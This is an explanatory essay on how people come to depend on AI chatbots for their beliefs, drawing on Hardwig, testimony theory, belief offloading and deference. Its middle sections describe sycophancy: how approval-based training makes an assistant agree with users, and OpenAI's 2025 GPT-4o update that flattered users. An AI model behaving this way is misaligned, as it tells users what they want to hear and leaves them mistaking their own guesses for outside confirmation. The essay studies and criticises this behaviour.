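# Epistemic dependence on AI assistants and beliefs built together with them

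## What is epistemic dependence, and what is different when the source is a chatbot?

Epistemic dependence is relying on another source for a belief, or for the reasons behind it, that one does not have oneself. Philosophers developed the idea to describe dependence between people, such as a patient who takes a cardiologist's word about her heart or a reader who takes a historian's word about a war. People now depend in the same way on AI assistants, also known as chatbots, which are conversational systems that run on large language models.

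In philosophy, a belief is anything a person takes to be true. It is justified when the person has good reasons for it. Someone can have good reasons for a false belief, or arrive at a true one by guessing. On the standard analysis, knowledge requires a belief that is both true and justified.

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for one person telling another something, in court or out of it. Lipton (1998) points out in *The Epistemology of Testimony* that people need the help of others even to know their own birthday or who their biological parents are. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when it works.

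The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces that argument with a sports result. A friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and you are clearly justified in believing her. A stranger tells you the same, and the case is murkier. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, reasons that do not themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. Both positions have a price. If I must confirm Alice's general reliability through Bill, and Bill's through Carly, I soon run out of people or come back to Alice. If I need no reasons at all, I may believe an anonymous blogger. (Whether a chatbot's output is testimony in the first place is a dispute of its own.)

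### Hardwig's argument

The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) by admitting that he believes a virtually endless list of things for which he has no evidence. These include that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction (a beat that comes too early).

Hardwig's argument involves an expert A, a layperson B and a proposition p. A has carried out the inquiry and holds the evidence for p. B has not carried out the inquiry and may be unable to. B also cannot judge how good A's evidence is, and perhaps cannot even follow it. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, because A has the training, has done the work and has the respect of others in the field. Hardwig maintains that these reasons make B's belief in p rational.

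Hardwig supports the claim mostly by considering what would follow from rejecting it. In any complex culture, people have collectively found out far more than one person could master. If rational belief required first-hand evidence, most beliefs would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who tried to think for himself about everything would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Experts depend on others too. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reports 47 observations of short-lived "charmed" particles. All 99 were experimentalists, unable to make the theoretical revisions that their result might call for, and many contributors to such a paper do not know how a given number in it was produced. He concludes that either people can know things without holding the evidence, or the knower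 in such cases is the community.

Critics have steadily objected to Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* calls this the no-evidence thesis and rejects it, arguing that B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe p is itself evidence for p. Hardwig anticipated this objection in a footnote. He replied that B's reasons depend logically on A's whether or not we call them evidence, and that most of his argument needs only this dependence. His reply seems right, because a chain of people taking each other's word has to end with someone who has the evidence, and the critics give no reason to think otherwise.

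Hardwig also sets limits on deference. A layperson who has no way to identify the experts cannot rationally defer to them. A layperson may also refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Even someone who takes every precaution can end up with a false belief, because credentials can mislead and the best experts of the day can be wrong.

### What protects a patient

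In the heartbeat example, a patient feels her heart skip. A cardiologist reads the trace, which the patient cannot read herself, and tells her that the extra beats are harmless.

Several safeguards protect her from a bad diagnosis, and she needs to understand very little about any of them. The cardiologist passed examinations and holds a licence. Colleagues have watched him work, and she can ask her family doctor what they think of him, as Hardwig suggests. She can get a second opinion on the trace, and she can sue if he is negligent. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, adds the institutions behind individual experts: peer review, careers that reward truthfulness, and penalties for intellectual dishonesty.

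Hardwig says that consulting more experts only extends and refines one's reliance on experts. That is true, but a second cardiologist's opinion is still valuable because the two cardiologists' mistakes will often have different causes. When they do, the second opinion is an independent check, which a patient can use without understanding any cardiology. If both cardiologists learned the same error from the same teacher, the patient gains less from the second opinion than she thinks.

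### How an assistant comes to agree

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal weights according to how far off each prediction was. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes a reply as a reasonable continuation of the text so far. The target at this stage is the likely next word, but replies are so often right because text about medicine, for example, is hard to continue well without having learned a good deal of medicine.

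OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps in ChatGPT's training. The company fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, then had it write responses, scored them and made high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combined several signals, including whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it.

A chatbot also takes the earlier conversation as input for each reply, so a hunch the user mentioned ten messages ago can shape the answer now. Some assistants keep memory across sessions too. They answer at any hour on almost any subject, whereas a cardiologist's appointments end and he has no professional view on a patient's marriage. Assistants also reach a very large public. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in spring 2025.

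Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To see how tuning on approval can produce it, suppose the patient writes that her skipped beats must come from coffee, and suppose she is wrong. Human raters compare pairs of possible replies, and developers fit a reward model, a program that gives higher scores to the kind of reply that raters prefer. If raters somewhat favour replies that go along with the user, the scores will too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method just described). In the idealised case, tuning reweights every possible reply:

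new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how strongly the training pushes towards reward. In an invented example, the untuned model blames the coffee in 30% of its replies and corrects the patient in the rest, and agreeing replies earn one point more than correcting ones. At β = 1 the share of agreeing replies rises to about 54%, and at β = 2 to about 76%. If the untuned model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share at β = 1 would still be less than 3%. So the effect is largest where the model was undecided, and very small where it was already confident regardless of what the user said.

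When optimisation pressure is weak, sycophancy grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting replies in cases where the user is wrong. Raters who reliably preferred correction would reduce it. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting replies score higher on average. In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. Their formula describes a perfect optimiser, which real training only approximates. On their account, though, the problem starts in human preferences, which optimisation then magnifies.

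Something similar happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also reported that memory made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

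According to OpenAI, it missed the problem because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the positive signals. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. User approval had helped to cause the fault and was also part of the test for faults, so the test was not an independent check.

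### Which protections carry over

Exam results are some evidence of a chatbot's competence, as they are of a human expert's. By 2023 GPT-4 had outperformed most human candidates on legal and medical exams, and models have improved a great deal since. But Heersmink and colleagues point out that a model's reliability may vary with how well its training data covers a subject, and that users cannot inspect the data. A cardiologist who knows little about kidneys will usually say so and refer the patient to someone else. An assistant can write equally fluently about hearts and kidneys, so the fluency that laypeople take as a sign of competence is weak evidence of it.

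A chatbot's reputation, based on test results and other users' reports, is a weaker guide than it seems because the model can change while the product's name stays the same. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year, and the company did not proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. A friend's good experience also may not carry over, because it came from a different conversation that included her own assumptions.

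As for liability, a company is responsible for the product, but ordinarily no one there has examined the reply before the patient reads it. Heersmink and colleagues borrow the phrase "epistemic responsibility gap" for this. For most instruments, some expert can confirm that they are working properly. Nobody can yet do this for a language model as a whole, though a cardiologist can judge a particular answer, and research on how models work internally may narrow the gap.

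A second opinion is the check that still works best with a chatbot, provided that it comes from another source. The patient can compare the answer with a medical reference or show it to her doctor, and many current assistants supply links that she can open. Asking again in the same conversation is a poor substitute, because her coffee theory is still part of the input. Starting a new conversation with memory off removes the theory, but the same model still answers. A rival company's assistant is more independent, but Marchal and colleagues warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways.

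An assistant has no good counterpart to the circle of people who know a human expert. A colleague may have seen the cardiologist's past mistakes, or know that he owns a share in the clinic to which he refers patients. The patient's exchange with an assistant is usually private, and no third person hears how she put the question. Sycophancy in this setting weakens Hardwig's argument in particular, because B's deference to A is rational on the grounds that A's reasons do not come from B. When an assistant endorses the coffee theory because the patient proposed it, the endorsement rests on her own say-so, and she mistakes her guess for an outside opinion. Human doctors give in to patients too, and Hardwig's worry about experts who bend to pressure covers them, but the patient has fewer ways of finding out when an assistant does it.

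Marchal and colleagues, however, expect assistants to help laypeople in this kind of consultation by putting jargon into plain words, looking for conflicts of interest and suggesting questions to ask the physician. Used this way, the assistant is an extra protection. Many people who ask an assistant about a skipped heartbeat at two in the morning have no cardiologist to ask at that hour. Hardwig's remark that a lesser expert's opinion is still better than the layperson's own applies to them, as long as the assistant is in fact better informed than they are.

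### Dependence, truth and the chance of finding out

Arguments about chatbots often confuse whether a person depends on the assistant, whether the resulting belief is true, and whether the person could find out if it were false. An example from Plato's *Meno*, retold in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, shows the difference. Travellers must rely on a guide, and Plato asks whether the guide has to know the way or whether a true belief about it is enough. If he has only a true belief, the travellers depend on him and still arrive. Whether they would have noticed a wrong turning depends on other things, such as landmarks and passers-by.

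The same distinctions apply to the patient. She depends on the assistant if she would not have formed her belief, or could not support it, without the assistant. By Hardwig's argument, this dependence is not a defect in itself. (Having an outside system form, keep or revise one's beliefs is now called belief offloading.) Whether her belief is true depends on the condition of her heart, so even a sycophantic reply is true if she happened to guess right. Whether she could discover an error depends on what other checks are available to her, such as a new trace, a doctor or a month without coffee. Heavy use of assistants is therefore not evidence that people believe falsehoods, and a high accuracy score does not show that users would catch the remaining errors.

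The chance of finding out also comes in degrees. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, discusses Claire, who grew up among racists, came to share their belief and later learns that it has no scientific support. She is free to change her mind, but if the AI behind her social media feed keeps showing her voices that agree with her, revising the belief becomes harder, and she may not notice why. Coeckelbergh is more concerned with feeds than chatbots, but the point applies to both. The patient can still book an appointment while she talks to the chatbot about coffee, but each reply that agrees with her gives her less reason to.

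## When does relying on a chatbot become being unable to believe or check without it?

In the strongest form of dependence, a person would not have arrived at a belief without the assistant and has no way to test it without the assistant. Some people are in this position, but the patient with the skipped heartbeat was not. She suspected coffee before she opened the chatbot, and a doctor could still prove her wrong with a new heart trace.

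A person can depend on an assistant to form a belief, meaning they would not have arrived at it otherwise, or to check a belief, meaning they can test it only through the assistant. Either kind of dependence can occur without the other.

A patient who cannot read her own heart trace can still ask a second cardiologist, so being unable to check something oneself is not enough for dependence for checking. Scientists can likewise rely on others in their research community to catch their mistakes, even if only a group can meet the standard of justification that scientific knowledge requires, as de Ridder argues in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (2014). A user alone with one assistant has no one else to catch mistakes.

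### Offloading a task and offloading a belief

Cognitive offloading means doing something physical to make a task easier on the mind, such as putting an appointment in a calendar. The term goes back to Risko and Gilbert (2016). *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) quotes their definition, along with later findings on the drawbacks of offloading. In three experiments with 172 participants each, Grinschgl and colleagues found that offloading improved performance on the task but lowered scores on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming and had to offload anyway, the memory loss almost disappeared. This suggests that the loss depends partly on what people are trying to remember.

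In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as attention and working memory. They expect skills to suffer when people hand over the tasks that keep them in practice, but think basic abilities may be less affected. By this distinction, testing a claim or judging a source looks like a learned skill.

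Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, treat belief offloading as a special case of cognitive offloading. A stored phone number just sits there until someone needs it, whereas a belief guides what a person does and infers, and other people can hold her answerable for it. Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for a belief p:

1. Dependence: the person comes to believe p because of the system's output, whose framing, synthesis or recommendation is a non-trivial cause of the belief.
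2. Commitment: the person goes on to reason from p or act on it.
3. Sustained conformity: the person's later thinking and behaviour stay in line with the original output, across time and in other settings.

In the main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a supermarket with a posh reputation. She goes there and keeps going. In time, other people see her as part of a posh set, and she sees herself that way too, although she does not endorse that identity. Left to herself, she might have picked the cheaper ALDI. The suggestion meets the dependence condition, the shopping trip meets the commitment condition, and the habit meets the sustained conformity condition.

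Guingrich and colleagues imagine a newcomer who asks a chatbot for a nearby shop with good prices and good products. The chatbot replies that Waitrose is closest but more expensive than ALDI, which is slightly further away. She chooses ALDI. They count this as mere cognitive offloading, because she left the search to the chatbot but made the decision herself.

The contrast is less sharp than Guingrich and colleagues suggest. The second newcomer believes ALDI is cheaper on the chatbot's word, acts on that belief, and will probably keep it, so the belief seems to meet all three conditions too. Guingrich and colleagues would presumably reply that she only retrieved information, which their dependence condition excludes. But accepting a price comparison from a chatbot also means believing something because the chatbot said it. She did use the facts to make her own choice, which matters, but this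 is a difference in how much she handed over to the chatbot.

Guingrich and colleagues introduce the three conditions as jointly necessary but then allow that offloading may already be under way when only dependence and commitment hold. They also say all three come in degrees. It seems best to treat dependence and commitment as the start of offloading and sustained conformity as the point at which the belief is established.

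### How one offloaded belief can move others

Guingrich and colleagues describe what happens next using an existing psychological model called BENDING, which represents a person's beliefs, evidence and perceived norms (what they think other people do or expect) as a network. A change in one belief affects its neighbours more when the links between them are stronger. A change in a central belief, which has many strong links, can therefore shift a large part of the network, while an outlying belief can change with little effect on the rest.

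In Guingrich and colleagues' second example, a user asks for help wording a message to a romantic partner about something the partner did. Drafting the message is cognitive offloading, but the assistant may add that the partner was inconsiderate or immature. The user comes to believe that the partner does not respect them, starts an argument because of it, and interprets later events the same way. Related beliefs about the partner may follow, which Guingrich and colleagues call a cascade. Acting on the belief can also reinforce it, because an argument can make the partner colder, and the coldness then looks like evidence of disrespect.

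Their taxonomy sorts cases partly by this spread. Offloading is basic when the belief comes directly from the exchange with the system, as with the choice of shop. It is non-basic, or cascading, when the belief rests on others that the person offloaded earlier. Someone who accepts a chatbot's judgment about which news outlets are reliable, and then believes what those outlets report, may acquire hundreds of beliefs this way without asking the chatbot about any of them. Offloading can also be local, affecting one belief or decision, or network-level, changing the connections among many beliefs.

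Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish intentional from unintentional offloading. They separate assisted offloading, where the user questions and refines the output, from automated offloading, where the user takes a finished conclusion at face value. Their most useful distinction is between offloading and delegation. A person who delegates has the assistant collect arguments for and against a policy and then makes up her own mind. A person who offloads endorses the policy mainly because the assistant did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses a related term from Shaw and Nave, *cognitive surrender*, for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Unlike an offloaded belief, which may last for years, surrender can be over in a minute.

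All of this is a conceptual proposal. Guingrich and colleagues did not measure cascades, and they say that the size and direction of the effects remain empirical questions.

### The comparison with a teacher

Suppose a pupil learns at school that whales are mammals. She believes it because of the lesson, where she also learned which features of an animal matter. She reasons from it and still believes it forty years later. She meets all three conditions, and nothing has gone wrong. Guingrich and colleagues could accept this, since their general definition covers offloading onto people and institutions as well as tools. The conditions would then describe much of ordinary education, and meeting them would not in itself be cause for concern.

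They do claim that the dependence condition separates belief offloading from traditional testimony. A human speaker passes on a belief, whereas the AI system "does not merely transmit a belief held elsewhere" but generates or frames one that the user would not have produced alone.

Philosophers have long disputed whether human testimony only transmits knowledge. The best-known counterexample is Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, who teaches evolutionary theory without believing it. Her pupils still come to know the theory, so they learn something from her that she does not know herself. One reply is that someone earlier in the chain knows it, such as the biologists whose books she read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, several philosophers have objected to this reply too, with cases meant to show that a hearer can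 gain knowledge even when the first speaker lacked it. Carter and Nickel raise such an objection in *On Testimony and Transmission*.

The claim also fits many chatbot answers poorly. When an assistant tells a user that smoking causes lung cancer, it relays what many people already know. Good teachers also routinely synthesise and frame material in ways their pupils could not have managed alone.

It is unclear whether an assistant has beliefs of its own. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model has no internal mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. Guingrich and colleagues themselves say it is an open question what belief-like structures, if any, such models contain.

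A narrower version of their claim still holds. When an assistant tells a user that her partner is immature, it may have composed a judgement that no person has ever made. If so, she has nobody to go back to, unlike the creationist teacher's pupils, who can go back to the biologists. A friend who said the same thing would at least believe it, and the user could ask her what she had seen.

A teacher also usually tries to leave her pupils able to manage without her. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin for the view that a system that gives users a verified conclusion has replaced their judgement, however accurate the conclusion is. That is too strict as a test of good belief, because schools teach plenty of conclusions this way and Hardwig showed why people must accept many of them. But it points to something Guingrich and colleagues'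 three conditions leave out, which is whether a person could discover that her belief was false. The conditions cover only where the belief came from and what effects it has. Even the Waitrose shopper could discover the truth, since Guingrich and colleagues mention that a friend may tell her about ALDI months later.

### Dependence for forming and dependence for checking

A student asks an assistant whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can ever be rational, and gets this proof. Take √2^√2. If it is rational, it is the example she needs. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

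(√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2

Suppose a student asks an assistant whether an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The assistant says yes and gives a proof using √2^√2. If that number is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so this is an example instead. The student would never have thought of this proof, but she knows that √2 is irrational and that the exponents multiply, so she can check every step herself. She depends on the assistant to form the belief but not to check it.

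Suppose a man suspects, before he consults a chatbot, that an old friend is gradually ending their friendship. He tells nobody except the chatbot. He pastes in the friend's messages, and the chatbot agrees that they seem distant. When a warm message arrives, the chatbot suggests that the friend feels guilty, and the man accepts that. He formed the belief without the chatbot, but he increasingly depends on it to check whether the belief is true.

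He could ask the friend, but the test would still depend on the assistant if he would not believe the answer until the assistant had interpreted it.

A person depends on the assistant for forming a belief if they would not have come to it without the assistant. This is true of the student but not of the man. A person depends on the assistant for checking a belief if, without the assistant today, they could not say what would count against the belief or would have no way of looking for it. The student can say that a mistake in the algebra would invalidate the proof, and she can look for one. The man cannot name anything that would count against his suspicion, because he takes both cold and warm messages as confirmation.

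Guingrich and colleagues describe beliefs that persist after a conversation with a chatbot ends, and also beliefs that a person maintains only through the system's continued affirmation. If the chatbot disappeared, the first kind would remain and the second might fade. A belief that remained might rest on reasons the person now has, or merely on habit. Asking what would count against the belief helps to tell which.

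The test for forming also gives a different result from Guingrich and colleagues' dependence condition when the person could have reached the belief another way. If the newcomer's neighbour would have recommended Waitrose the next morning, the chatbot still caused her belief, but she did not need it. The counterfactual test seems better for judging what people have become unable to do.

### Why both kinds come in degrees

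Failing to check is also different from being unable to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, click a link to verify it, though nearly all of them could. According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some users trust chatbots by default and rarely verify anything, while others stay sceptical whatever the circumstances. People's prior trust in chatbots and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot both predicted how they relied on it.

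People who neglect to check a chatbot's answers could still become unable to do so if they lose the habit of comparing sources. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that a list of search results encourages users to weigh sources against each other, whereas with a single synthesised answer they may leave that judgement to the system. This is a position paper, and it does not establish that users have lost the skill.

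A person's dependence also varies with what she can already do. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) give the example of Agnes, who has very little autonomy when she uses the writing assistant Grammarly at nine years old, and a great deal when she uses the same software as a professional editor. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people still believe they are competent as they become dependent. Conversely, people can seem dependent when they are not. A participant in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, described people who were "not able to initiate projects without brainstorming with AI". The participant was describing how the habit looks or feels, which sounds like dependence on AI for forming beliefs, but some of those people might manage well without it if they had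 to.

A person can offload some parts of a single piece of work and not others. *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students doing mathematics with language models, recommends describing offloading part by part. In its example, a student wants to understand why the product of two matrices can be zero, explores the question with the model, and then lets the model write the solution. She has offloaded the work her teacher set but may still have achieved her own goal.

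Subject matter makes a large difference, particularly to whether a person can check what an assistant says. A programmer can run the code it wrote, but she may have no comparable test for its opinion of her marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that subject matter also affects how far someone's word can justify a belief. A friend's word is plainly enough to justify believing that the taco truck is open, but it is much less clear that it can justify believing that eating meat is wrong or that the mural on the truck is beautiful.

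### The objection from GPS

Satellite navigation ended skill with the sextant, which had replaced steering by the stars, and sailors are better off. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an essay for The Atlantic, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that in such cases individual skill declined while overall performance improved. He considers most losses of skill benign. The blogger carlolc makes the same point about long division in *No, AI won't deskill students*. Few people can now do it on paper with much confidence, but they have lost nothing they still need.

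It is hard to say what harm follows if someone can no longer write a polite complaint to the gas company without a chatbot. This is a good objection to general alarm about dependence.

Even navigation does not fully support the objection, though. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which habitual GPS use harmed spatial memory. A piece from the National Education Policy Center describes Inuit hunters who still needed to understand the land after they adopted rifles and snowmobiles. With GPS, they could travel successfully while knowing almost nothing about it, and the loss of wayfinding skill had consequences.

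Some skills are also worth keeping in reserve. Appiah reports that the US Naval Academy brought back basic training in celestial navigation because it was worried about GPS jamming. He adds that a few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. One navigator can fix the position of a whole ship, but relying on a few skilled people works less well for private beliefs. The man with the distant friend has told nobody else about the messages, so nobody else can check them.

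The objection is weakest for the skill of checking itself. A sailor who has never held a sextant will still notice sooner or later that his GPS receiver is faulty, because the harbour will not be where it should be. Many beliefs never get such a test. If a person can no longer tell good reasons from bad ones about her marriage or her employer, she may never discover that she is wrong about them, and she also loses the means of noticing that her other skills have gone. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a version of this problem in the workplace, where practitioners must supervise work that they could not do themselves while remaining responsible for the result.

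Appiah also exempts what he calls constitutive skills, such as judgement, imagination and empathy, because losing them would change who people are. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) gives a more definite list: the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime, the skills that democratic decision-making needs, and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral judgement. Whether AI can simulate moral judgement is open to dispute, and the case for keeping a skill should not depend on machines being bad at it. The argument from informed decisions is stronger, because a person needs that capacity to decide which of her other skills she can safely give up.

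## When is it reasonable to defer to a chatbot?

A user defers to a chatbot when she believes an answer because the chatbot gave it, with little or no weighing of her own reasons. This is reasonable when the chatbot is more reliable than she is on that kind of question and she has no good reason to think this answer is an exception. Users are rarely certain that either condition is met, and philosophers disagree about what a user may assume when she is uncertain. They also disagree about whether she loses anything by deferring when the answer is right.

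### Can a chatbot give testimony?

A driver who looks at her fuel gauge relies on an instrument. If a passenger tells her the tank is half full, she relies on testimony. A chatbot answers in sentences, as the passenger does, but as with the gauge, no person is speaking.

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, puts beliefs from chatbots in their own category, "technology-based beliefs". Freiman argues that theories of instruments cover whether the device is reliable and whether the user perceives it correctly, but give little account of the content of a sentence. Theories of testimony do cover content, but they usually assume a speaker who intends to tell the hearer something, can answer for it, and can be trusted as one person trusts another. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker accordingly classes automated train announcements as fake testimony.

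Other philosophers accept machine testimony outright. Green argues that a separate category is unnecessary because beliefs we get from machines have the same content and standing as beliefs we get from people, come from the same abilities in the hearer, and feel the same to her. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony and rejects Freiman's intermediate category. Freiman replies that treating people and machines alike would mean either crediting machines with intentions, responsibility and trustworthiness or revising all the concepts that assume a human speaker. This objection is a reason to be careful with the word "testimony", but it doesn't help a user decide whether to believe a given answer.

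A chatbot's answer might be the testimony of the people who wrote its training text, though Freiman objects that they never intended to tell this user anything. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model absorbs what people have testified without gaining the standing of a testifier. It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns in what people said better than who said it, where it came from and what counted against it. If so, an answer about skipped heartbeats could reflect what thousands of doctors have written but miss that some of them later changed their minds.

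A stricter view is that only an accountable speaker can testify. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating assertion as an action for which the speaker can be held responsible. It argues that because machines cannot be held responsible for their actions, they cannot be held to account for the quality of their claims either. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says, in more everyday terms, that people who assert something in public should stake some of their reputation on it.

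*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a possible reply, using the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an employee's announcement is an assertion, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? A defender of chatbots can admit that the computer has no beliefs or intentions, call its output "quasi-assertion", and argue that listeners may gain knowledge from the words in the same way whatever the speaker's state of mind. This seems right about the loudspeaker, but an airport takes responsibility for its announcements and would soon find out if they sent passengers to the wrong gate, whereas nobody hears about most of a chatbot's mistakes.

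Non-reductionists about testimony let hearers believe people by default. On their view, users may also believe a chatbot by default if its output is testimony, but if the output is more like an instrument reading, they first need some positive reason to think the chatbot reliable. Reductionists require positive reasons in either case, so for them the classification makes very little difference to whether a user's belief is justified. Requiring positive reasons seems better for chatbots. Believing strangers is sensible partly because they usually have something to lose by being wrong, and a chatbot does not.

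Many users probably don't apply that requirement. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people argue with chatbots and express frustration at evasive answers, which is how they would treat an informant, not a gauge. Chatbots' first-person language and apologies encourage this, so a user who wants to treat the output as mere data has to resist the design.

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, compares two standards for when a belief taken from a chatbot is justified. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as eyesight, even if the believer has no idea how the process works. Internalists hold that the believer must be aware of the justification. Schneider thought the chatbots of 2024 failed both standards, because they made too many errors and users could not say how an answer came about, what data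 lay behind it, whether anyone had tampered with the system, or how to trace a mistake.

Models have become much more accurate since then, so the strength of the complaint about reliability now depends heavily on the question. The internalist demands are still hard to meet because users cannot trace how a model reached its answer, though patients cannot trace a cardiologist's diagnosis either. Schneider allows people to rely on experts who can trace the reasoning, but even experts can explain a language model's answer only in general terms.

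### Should the answer replace the user's own reasons?

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict on a question should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. Joseph Raz developed the idea for practical authorities such as the law, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. A patient who blames coffee for her symptoms would, on this view, stop counting that theory for or against her cardiologist's diagnosis.

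The main support for preemption is the track-record argument: if a source is more reliable than you are, mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate. Suppose a user has 100 yes-or-no questions about whether certain medicines are safe to take together. The assistant would answer 90 correctly, and she would answer 70 correctly on her own. She gets 90 if she always defers, but only 80 on average if she sides with herself in a random half of their disagreements.

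If her errors and the assistant's are independent, she can't do better by weighing the two opinions, because weighing them properly leads her to the assistant's answer every time. They agree on 66 of the 100 questions and are both right on 63 of those. They disagree on the other 34, of which the assistant gets 27 right and she gets 7 right. So when they disagree, the assistant is nearly four times as likely as she is to be right.

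The user's own opinion is still worth keeping because it changes how confident she should be, even though in this example it never gives her reason to reject the assistant's answer. That answer is about 95% likely to be right when she agrees with it (63 out of 66) and about 79% likely when she disagrees (27 out of 34). If she simply replaced her own view with the assistant's, she would be 90% confident in both cases. If a wrong answer could put her in hospital, the difference between 95% and 79% may decide whether she rings a pharmacist.

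It is unclear where she would get the 90% figure. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that no single figure for a chatbot's reliability makes sense, because reliability varies with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. Magnus also argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority at all, because it has a model of what people say but no separate model of the world, and so has no concern for truth. This second argument is less convincing, since a fuel gauge has no concern for truth either and drivers are right to believe its reading. The first is a more serious problem, because the track-record argument requires knowing how often the chatbot has been right.

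### Lange's alternative to preemption

Unlike Magnus, Lange (2025) thinks in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". On the definition he adopts, an authority is someone who is much better placed than you to find the truth in some area, who is able and prepared to help you, and whom you correctly recognise as such. He thinks an AI system's better position and reliability are what matter. Some philosophers would object that machines lack beliefs, but Lange answers that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, which counts against any definition that requires beliefs.

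Even so, Lange rejects preemption for AI. An authority can overlook something the layperson knows, and users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered their reasons. Preemption can also keep people deferring to a bad authority they have learned to trust, and Lange thinks an AI system gives them fewer warning signs because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt. Finally, he objects that people who give up their own reasons may get none in return. For example, a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most heavily gives up her own basis for the diagnosis and receives only the system's conclusion.

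These objections apply more to the narrow diagnostic systems in Lange's examples than to chatbots. A chatbot often expresses doubt, and it gives reasons when asked. But those reasons may not be what produced the answer, and the doubt it expresses may not match its chance of being wrong. The objection about overlooked facts, however, applies fully to chatbots, because a chatbot often has only the information the user thought to mention.

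Lange proposes a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason to be combined with the user's own. In practice, the user defers by default but holds back or reconsiders in any of these situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
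- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Defenders of preemption can accept much of this list. Lange notes that Constantin and Grundmann, who defend a form of it, already allow for doubts about a source's credibility. The clearest disagreement is over the last situation, where the user's own reasons about the question count again.

Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they have a well-defined task and have gone through clinical validation. A general chatbot answers questions about medicines, relationships and history, and nobody has validated it for all of them. So on Lange's account, a user should not defer to it by default on everything, although its answer can still be good evidence.

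### What it is worth to know when the source fails

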